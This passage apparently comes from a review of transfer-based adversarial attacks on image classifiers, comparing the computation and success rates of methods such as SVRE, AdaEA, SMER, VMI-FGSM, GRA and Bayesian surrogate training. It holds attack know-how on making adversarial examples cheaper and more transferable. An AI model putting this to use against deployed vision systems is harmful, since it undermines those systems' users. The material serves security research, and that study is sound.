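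On 1,000 images, the plain ensemble would take about half a minute and SVRE about three and a half minutes. The extra time is no obstacle to an attacker with a few images, but it matters more to researchers who test many attacks on thousands of images using several surrogates.

How much the extra time helped depended on the target. In the same paper's ImageNet tests with momentum but without DI, SVRE raised the average success rate on eight convolutional networks from 46.3% to 51.5% but lowered it on nine transformers from 39.3% to 37.1%. On CIFAR-10, with both momentum and DI, SVRE raised the average by 20 points on convolutional networks and 28 on transformers, but CWA did better on both groups in about a quarter of the time.

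AdaEA was faster than SVRE but used twice the memory, which the paper attributes to the gradient information AdaEA saves to evaluate the surrogates. SMER used less memory than SVRE but took more than three times as long, perhaps because it reweights at every inner step.

Attacks that use the same number of evaluations can also take different amounts of time. Yi Zhao and colleagues set their averaging attack, Admix and an attack called TAIG-R to the same number of forward and backward passes. On an older card, the RTX 3090, averaging took 0.56 seconds per image, Admix 0.57 and TAIG-R 1.42. They attribute TAIG-R's longer time to its use of integrated gradients, which accumulate gradients along a path between two images. The times from the two papers aren't comparable because the hardware and surrogates differ.

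### Getting more from fewer samples

The simplest way to reduce computation is to use fewer copies. Yi Zhao and colleagues found that five copies noticeably improved on the attack without averaging, and that success levelled off above 15. Using five instead of 15 would cut a ten-step attack from 150 evaluations to 50.

Making better use of each sample can also reduce the number needed. In one test, GRA with five neighbours slightly outperformed VNI-FGSM with 20, using 60 evaluations instead of about 210. Li and colleagues' combined attack uses only one noisy copy per step.

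The gradient-guided sampling that Niu and colleagues introduced in 2025 improves transfer but does not reduce the number of evaluations for a given number of neighbours. The neighbours also can't be sampled in parallel, because the position of each depends on the gradient at the previous one. With 20 neighbours, ten steps would take at least 200 sequential rounds, compared with ten for independent noise. Niu and colleagues leave extending the method to VMI-FGSM for future work.

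For ensembles, SEA limits the computation per iteration, but the attacker still needs to have every surrogate in its pool.

### Training better surrogates instead

An attacker can also use computation before the attack begins. *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks* (Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2020) starts from the attacker's uncertainty about the target's weights. Training the same architecture twice on the same data gives different weights, because the starting weights and the order of the images are random. An adversarial example should therefore work on many plausible sets of weights.

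The method collects sets of related surrogates during a single training run, which it divides into cycles. Each cycle begins with large updates that move the network to a new region of weights. It then switches to smaller updates with added noise and saves the weights at regular intervals.

Each step of the attack uses the gradient of only one saved network per architecture, and the next step uses another, so the number of gradient evaluations doesn't grow with the number of saved networks. A ten-step attack with one architecture takes ten gradient evaluations.

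On ImageNet, this approach reached a 94% success rate with 2.4 exaflops ($2.4 \times 10^{18}$ arithmetic operations) of training, compared with 11.6 exaflops for an ensemble of separately trained networks. Gubri and colleagues found that, against a target with the same architecture, a conventional ensemble needed at least 2.51 times as much training to do equally well. In that least favourable case, the single run matched 4.3 separately trained networks while using about as much computation as training 1.7.

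Compared with three methods that change only the attack (SGM, DI and Ghost Networks), each used on one conventionally trained network, the new surrogate alone did better in 105 of 120 cases. Using the new surrogate with any of the three raised success by 3.8 to 56.2 points.

The reduction in training depends on the attacker knowing the target's architecture, which is ruled out in a strict transfer attack. When the architecture was unknown and training budgets were equal, the change in success ranged from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 83.2 points.

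Training takes much more computation than attacking a few images. If one gradient evaluation on ResNet-50 takes roughly 12 billion operations, 2.4 exaflops is about 200 million evaluations, as many as VMI-FGSM adds when attacking a million images at 200 extra evaluations per image. CSA's four surrogates took 69.6 hours each to train, and more than half of that time was spent measuring the gap between training and validation accuracy. With momentum, CSA averaged 50.5% on the nine transformers in the ImageNet tests, only 2.1 points more than SMER, which needs no special training.

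Gubri and colleagues' method adds less computation for an attacker who has to train a surrogate anyway. By the estimate above, it takes about 70% more computation than training one ordinary network, and every later attack benefits from it. An attacker who can download suitable public networks doesn't have to train them, so starting with a plain ensemble of those takes less computation.
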